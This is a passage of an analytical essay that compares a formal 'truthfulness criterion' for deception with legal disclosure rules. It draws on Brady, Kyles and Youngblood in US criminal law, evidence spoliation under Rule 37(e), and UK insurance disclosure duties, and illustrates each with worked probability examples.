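When buyers reason correctly, concealment lowers the price that uninformed firms get. If buyers are too trusting, uninformed firms get a fair price and the buyers bear the loss instead. Trusting buyers are also deceived in the traditional sense whenever a firm conceals a value and means them to think it has nothing to report, because they then have a false belief about what the firm knows, like Nora's belief about the empty doormat.

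Experience would correct only part of this mistake. Buyers who kept paying 1/2 when the firm was silent would discover that the products were worth 0.35 on average, and if they lowered their price to match, it would get close to 1/3 after a few more rounds. But even after learning that a product was worth, say, 0.1, a buyer still couldn't tell whether the firm had hidden the value or never known it.

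## Evidence the prosecutor never saw

A buyer who can't tell whether a firm hid a bad result or never had one can only adjust what she pays, but a court in the same position can make a rule. One possible rule is that what the silent party knew doesn't matter.

American criminal law comes close to this. Before John Brady's trial for murder, his lawyer asked to see what a companion had told the authorities. According to TMCEC's *Brady v. Maryland* (2023), a summary by a training centre for Texas courts, the prosecution showed him several statements but withheld one in which the companion admitted the actual killing. Brady learned of it only after his conviction, his sentence and a failed appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that suppressing favourable evidence which the accused has requested violates due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees,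 if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment. This holds "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". (Brady got a new trial only on his punishment, because the confession was admissible only on that question.)

Later cases dropped the need for a request. But Brady's prosecutors had the confession, so his case didn't settle what happens when the prosecutor has never seen the evidence.

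### What only the police knew

In September 1984, a man shot Dolores Dye, aged 60, in a supermarket car park in New Orleans and drove away in her red Ford. Two days later, an informant known as Beanie rang the police. He said he had bought a red car from a friend called Curtis Kyles and was afraid it was Dye's. The police found the murder weapon behind Kyles's stove and Dye's purse in his rubbish. Kyles said that Beanie had planted them. The first jury could not agree, but a second convicted Kyles, and he received a death sentence.

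Kyles's lawyer had asked for any evidence that might help him, and the prosecution had replied that there was none. But the police had statements from six eyewitnesses, one of whom described the gunman as 5 feet 4 or 5 inches tall and another as close to six feet. They also had several conflicting accounts from Beanie, evidence linking him to a different murder, and a memo about searching the rubbish, which they wrote after he suggested the purse might be there. Kyles's car wasn't on their list of the cars in the car park that night, although prosecutors suggested to the jury that he had left it there.

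The prosecutors did know some of this. The chief prosecutor interviewed Beanie between the two trials, heard him change his story again, and kept the notes from the defence. But Louisiana argued that some of the evidence had not reached the prosecutor until after the trial. It had also argued in the lower courts that it should not be held responsible for what only the police knew.

In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It held that a prosecutor has a duty to learn of evidence favourable to the defendant that is known to anyone acting for the government in the case, including the police. The Court reasoned that only the prosecution can know what it has not disclosed, so the prosecution has to judge when that evidence matters. Police officers sometimes fail to pass evidence on, but prosecutors can set up procedures to get it. Excusing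 a prosecutor's ignorance would therefore leave the police to decide what a fair trial required. Kyles got a new trial. After three more juries failed to agree, the state dropped the case in 1998.

The ruling treats the police and the prosecutors as a single signaller. This addresses the problem of Evans and colleagues' sincere but misinformed company spokesperson, because a prosecutor can sincerely tell the court that he has nothing to disclose and still violate the defendant's rights. If honesty means conveying what one has observed, *Kyles* requires the team as a whole to be honest, and the prosecutor's own honesty is not enough.

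The truthfulness criterion usually gives the same result. Suppose a prosecutor wants a conviction, and his only choice is whether to ask the police for the rest of their file, which he would then have to hand over in full. If the jury is going to convict without it, asking can only hurt his case, so he doesn't ask. Like the car seller who avoids inspecting the brakes, he has an incentive to deceive. But a prosecutor who doesn't care about the verdict and could ask without any burden has no such incentive, even though his duty under *Kyles* is the same.

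*Brady* also protects only the defendant. Suppose a corrupt prosecutor wants an acquittal and buries the defendant's confession. The jury acts differently than it would have if it had seen the confession, so the criterion can count this as deception, but the prosecutor has not violated any of the defendant's rights.

### When many small omissions add up

The two standards also differ in how much the missing evidence has to matter. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, any difference in what the target does is enough. The U.S. Supreme Court requires a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would have changed the result. Suppression meets this standard if it undermines confidence in the verdict, and an acquittal need not have been more likely than not. The Court declined to require prosecutors to open their whole file to the defence.

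In *Kyles* the Court also insisted on judging the suppressed evidence as a whole. To see why, suppose the evidence at trial puts the odds of guilt at 99 to 1, the jury convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.95, and the police have three undisclosed statements, each of which would independently halve the odds.

| Statements disclosed | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
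| None | 99 to 1 | 0.990 | Guilty |
| One | 49.5 to 1 | 0.980 | Guilty |
| Two | 24.75 to 1 | 0.961 | Guilty |
| Three | 12.375 to 1 | 0.925 | Not guilty |

A court that considered the statements one at a time would find that none of them mattered. The truthfulness criterion can produce the same result. If V is a single statement, showing it to the jury changes nothing, so the prosecution has no incentive to deceive the jury about it. The prosecution has an incentive only if V is the whole file. As with Nora's forecast, the criterion's result depends on which fact someone chooses for V.

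### Evidence that nobody had tested

The prosecutor's duty to learn covers what someone on the government's side already knows. *Arizona v. Youngblood* concerned evidence that might have cleared a man if anyone had examined it properly in time.

In October 1983, a man abducted and sexually assaulted a ten-year-old boy in Arizona. A doctor took swabs, which the police refrigerated. The police also took the boy's clothes but did not refrigerate them. A police criminologist determined from the samples that sexual contact had occurred, but did not then run tests to identify the attacker. The boy picked Larry Youngblood out of a set of photographs. The criminologist first examined the clothes in January 1985. He found semen stains but could not get a blood group from them.

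At trial, an expert for each side testified about what tests might have shown if they had been done earlier or on properly refrigerated clothes. The judge told the jurors that if the State had lost or destroyed evidence, they could infer that the truth was against the State's interest. They convicted Youngblood anyway. An Arizona appeal court overturned the conviction, though it did not accuse the police of bad faith.

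In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The State had not concealed anything it knew, and Youngblood's own expert had access to the laboratory reports, the swab and the clothes. Youngblood complained that the police had let potentially useful evidence decay, and the Court held that this violates due process only if the defendant can show bad faith. The Court reasoned that otherwise courts would have to guess what unexamined material would have revealed, and the police would have to keep anything that might conceivably matter. It added that the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test.

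The meaning of bad faith is not entirely clear when someone doesn't know what the evidence would show. In a footnote, the Court tied bad faith to whether the police knew the evidence's value to the defence when they lost it. Read strictly, this would excuse an officer who threw away an untested swab because it *might* clear the suspect, since he would not know that it would. But the Court also said the rule covers cases where the police's own conduct indicates that the evidence could exonerate the defendant. The officer's conduct does indicate that, just as burning a letter unread indicates that it might have contained bad news. The second passage gives the more sensible rule.

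Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the rule too broad, because the loss of some evidence could, in his view, make a trial unfair even if nobody had acted in bad faith. He did not think this was such a case, because the jurors had declined to draw the inference the judge offered them. That suggested to him that the other evidence was overwhelming and that the lost evidence was very unlikely to have helped Youngblood. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that the Constitution guarantees a fair trial and not merely "a 'good faith' try at a fair trial".

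Stevens was wrong about what the evidence would have shown. In 2000, at the request of Youngblood's lawyers, the police had what was left of the samples tested with newer DNA methods, and the results excluded him. Prosecutors dismissed the charges. The DNA profile later matched Walter Cruise, who was in prison in Texas for other crimes, and a court convicted him of the assault in 2002. The jurors' confidence was poor evidence of what good tests would have shown, because it presumably rested on the boy's identification of Youngblood, which those tests could have contradicted.

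The exoneration shows that the rule can harm an innocent defendant. It doesn't prove that the police acted in bad faith, because it doesn't change what they knew in 1983.

### Known to someone, or to no one

So the constitutional line falls between evidence whose value someone on the government's side knows and evidence whose value nobody knows. A California ruling excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, quotes the Supreme Court's later summary of the distinction, which calls the two kinds "material exculpatory" and "potentially useful" evidence. The eyewitness statements in *Kyles* were the first kind, because police officers had heard them and written them down, while the stains in *Youngblood* were the second. Police who fear what a test would show therefore have a reason not to run it, like the firms that avoid testing their own products.

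The truthfulness criterion does not make this distinction. Let V be what prompt tests would have shown, and assume they would have settled whether the defendant was guilty. The jurors convicted a man they would have acquitted if they had known V, so the police did not signal V truthfully. Whether the police had an incentive to deceive depends on how much money and effort refrigeration and testing would have taken. If they left the clothes out to save a little trouble, the criterion treats them the same way as the inspector who saves 0.01 by not looking at the brakes.

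But Stevens pointed out that the police had at least as much interest in preserving the evidence as the person they later accused, because they were still looking for the attacker. If he is right, their failure to preserve it was just a mistake. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't cover mistakes, because it applies only when everyone's policy is a best response. A badly run laboratory may therefore not count as deceptive, even though it leaves a jury just as ignorant as a lazy one does.

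### Destroying records unread

A party in a civil case may be tempted to get rid of a damaging record. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose text e-Discovery Team reproduces, applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for litigation but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court can impose severe measures only if it finds an "intent to deprive", meaning that the party wanted to stop its opponent from using the information in the case. It may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

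*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that several federal appeal courts allowed the unfavourable presumption for mere negligence before this version took effect in December 2015. It adds that the change does not apply to tangible evidence. A party that carelessly loses a paper letter can thus face a different rule from one that carelessly loses an email. According to the National Law Review, the committee that drafted the rule meant to reject decisions that allowed the presumption for negligence or gross negligence.

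Logikcull's *Proving Intent to Deprive Under Rule 37(e)(2)* quotes the committee's reasoning that someone who destroys evidence to keep an opponent from using it probably does so because it is unfavourable, whereas losing it through carelessness does not suggest this. The law firm Skadden (2018) explains that the severe measures need no separate proof that the loss harmed the other side, because the finding of intent can support that inference too.

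This inference makes sense when the destroyer has read the records. But as worded, the rule requires only an intention to deprive someone of information, and a party can intend this without knowing what the information is. The inference is then much weaker. Suppose a lorry has been in an accident, and there is a 30% chance that its electronic recorder shows the driver was at fault. The driver's own account has an 80% chance of being right, whether or not he was at fault.

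| What the company has learned | When it destroys the recording | Probability that the recording showed fault, if destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| What the recording shows | If it shows fault | 1 |
| Only the driver's account | If the driver admits fault | 0.63 |
| Nothing | Always | 0.3 |

A company that has neither played the recording nor spoken to the driver cannot base its decision to destroy the recording on what the recording shows. The decision is therefore not evidence of fault, and a court that treats it as such is not drawing a logical inference. But companies usually know something about their own accidents, so most cases probably belong in the middle row.

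Another justification for the presumption is that it removes the reason to destroy the recording. Suppose the injured person claims 100 and can prove her case only with the recording. If the company keeps the recording unread, it expects to pay 30. If the company destroys it, it pays nothing unless the court finds that it meant to deprive her of the evidence. If that happens with probability r and the presumption then decides the case, the company expects to pay 100r, so it does better to keep the recording if r is above 0.3.

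If the company has played the recording and knows that it shows fault, it is certain to pay 100 if it keeps the recording. Destroying it costs only 100r, so, leaving aside fines and criminal charges, destruction is worth the risk whenever there is any chance of escaping the finding. The presumption therefore deters companies that don't know what the recording shows better than companies that do, although the committee's reasoning fits the second kind much better.

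This calculation depends heavily on how easily a court finds intent. In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a man sought the presumption because a video of police officers using a Taser on him was missing. The federal appeal court held in 2025 that the party asking for such sanctions must show that intent to deprive was more likely than not.

Courts rarely get a confession of intent, so they have to infer it, sometimes from neglect. *Moody v. CSX Transportation* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, arose from a 2006 accident in which a railway car began to move as Wakeesha Moody tried to crawl under it. According to eDiscovery Law's summary of the ruling, *Moody v. CSX Transp* (2017), the defendants saved data from the train's event recorder on a laptop and uploaded it to a central store without checking that the upload had worked. After the laptop malfunctioned, they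 destroyed it along with the original files. The uploaded copy turned out to be unreadable, and they had not tried to open it for more than four years.

The court called this failure "unfathomable". It found no credible explanation for the defendants' conduct, and eDiscovery Law reports that the court considered this enough to support a finding that they intended to deprive Moody of the evidence. The court allowed the unfavourable presumption but refused to strike out the defence.

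The decision shows how hard it can be to tell intent from neglect. A company that feared the file's contents would be expected to leave it unopened for four years, but so would a company that never thought about it. The difference would not matter under the truthfulness criterion, provided that checking the file had some cost and its contents would have changed the verdict. Under Rule 37(e), however, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company only if the company acted with intent.

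### What an insurance applicant should have found out

English insurance law has moved from a rule about what people know towards one about what they should have found out. An insurer depends on information that the applicant holds, so the law traditionally required applicants to volunteer every fact that mattered to the risk. In *Joel v Law Union and Crown Insurance* (1908), a dispute over a life policy, Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton set the limit of this duty: "you cannot disclose what you do not know". An applicant who did not know that he was ill therefore had nothing to disclose. But an applicant who did know could not defend his silence by saying that he thought the illness unimportant, if a reasonable person would have realised that it mattered.

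This limit is easy to defend when it applies to a person's health. It works less well for a large company, where the person who buys the insurance may know very little about the factory. The Insurance Act 2015, which governs business insurance in the United Kingdom, requires a company to disclose what it knows or ought to know. The company's knowledge includes that of its senior managers and the people responsible for its insurance. It ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed, including information held elsewhere in the organisation or by outsiders such as its agents.

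The Act also treats a person as knowing something if he suspected it and would have known it had he not deliberately refrained from confirming it or asking about it. Lawyers call this blind-eye knowledge.

Suppose a company wants to insure a warehouse that has faulty wiring. The insurer accepts most warehouses at a fixed premium but would refuse this one if it knew about the wiring.

| What the company has done | Does it have to disclose the fault under the Act? | Incentive to deceive under the truthfulness criterion |
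|---|---|---|
| Its insurance manager has read an electrician's report on the fault | Yes | Yes |
| The report is in the maintenance department's files, and the insurance manager hasn't asked for it | Yes, if a reasonable search would have found it | Yes |
| A director suspects a fault and tells the electrician not to look | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody suspects a fault, and nobody has paid for an inspection | Probably not | Yes |
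| No available inspection could detect the fault | No | No |

The second row resembles *Kyles* and the fourth resembles *Youngblood*. A duty to search available information requires a company to collect what its own people know, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to create new information by paying for a test. The truthfulness criterion doesn't distinguish between collecting information and creating it, and in the fourth row it would apply even if the inspection cost more than the warehouse was worth. Requiring a reasonable search is a better rule for that case because it considers how much effort we can fairly expect of people.

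The third row goes further than a strict reading of the *Youngblood* footnote. The director doesn't know that the wiring is faulty, just as the officer doesn't know that the swab would clear the suspect. But the Act treats the director as knowing, because his suspicion is the reason for his ignorance. It would not cover someone who routinely avoided every inspection and had no particular suspicion.

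### Nondisclosure without deceit

Breaching one of these duties is not always deception. In English law, deceit normally requires a false statement, and the House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that the speaker must know it is false, not believe it, or not care whether it is true. Michael, who vouched for a bridge without any view of its condition, could be liable for deceit under this test if Gertrude relied on him and suffered a loss. A company that silently fails to search its files has usually not committed deceit, although it may have broken its duty to the insurer. A prosecutor can lose a conviction under *Brady* because of a police statement he had never heard of, but the ruling does not mean that he lied.

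The Insurance Act keeps the two questions apart by making the remedy depend on the company's state of mind. The insurer gets a remedy only if it shows that, without the breach, it would have refused the contract or insisted on different terms. This test is close to the comparison in Ward and colleagues' definition, since both depend on what the target would have done with the information. The insurer must also prove that the breach was deliberate or reckless, meaning that the company knew it was breaking its duty or didn't care, before it can keep the premiums and refuse every claim regardless of what it would have done instead.

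For other breaches, the law tries to put the insurer in roughly the position it would have been in after full disclosure. Suppose the insurer charged £6,000 but would have charged £10,000 if it had seen the report in the maintenance department's files. It can reduce each payment to 60 per cent, so the company receives £300,000 on a claim for £500,000. If a director suspected the fault and, not caring about the duty to disclose, stopped the electrician from looking, the insurer can refuse to pay anything. The insurer was equally uninformed in both cases, and the truthfulness criterion would not distinguish between them.
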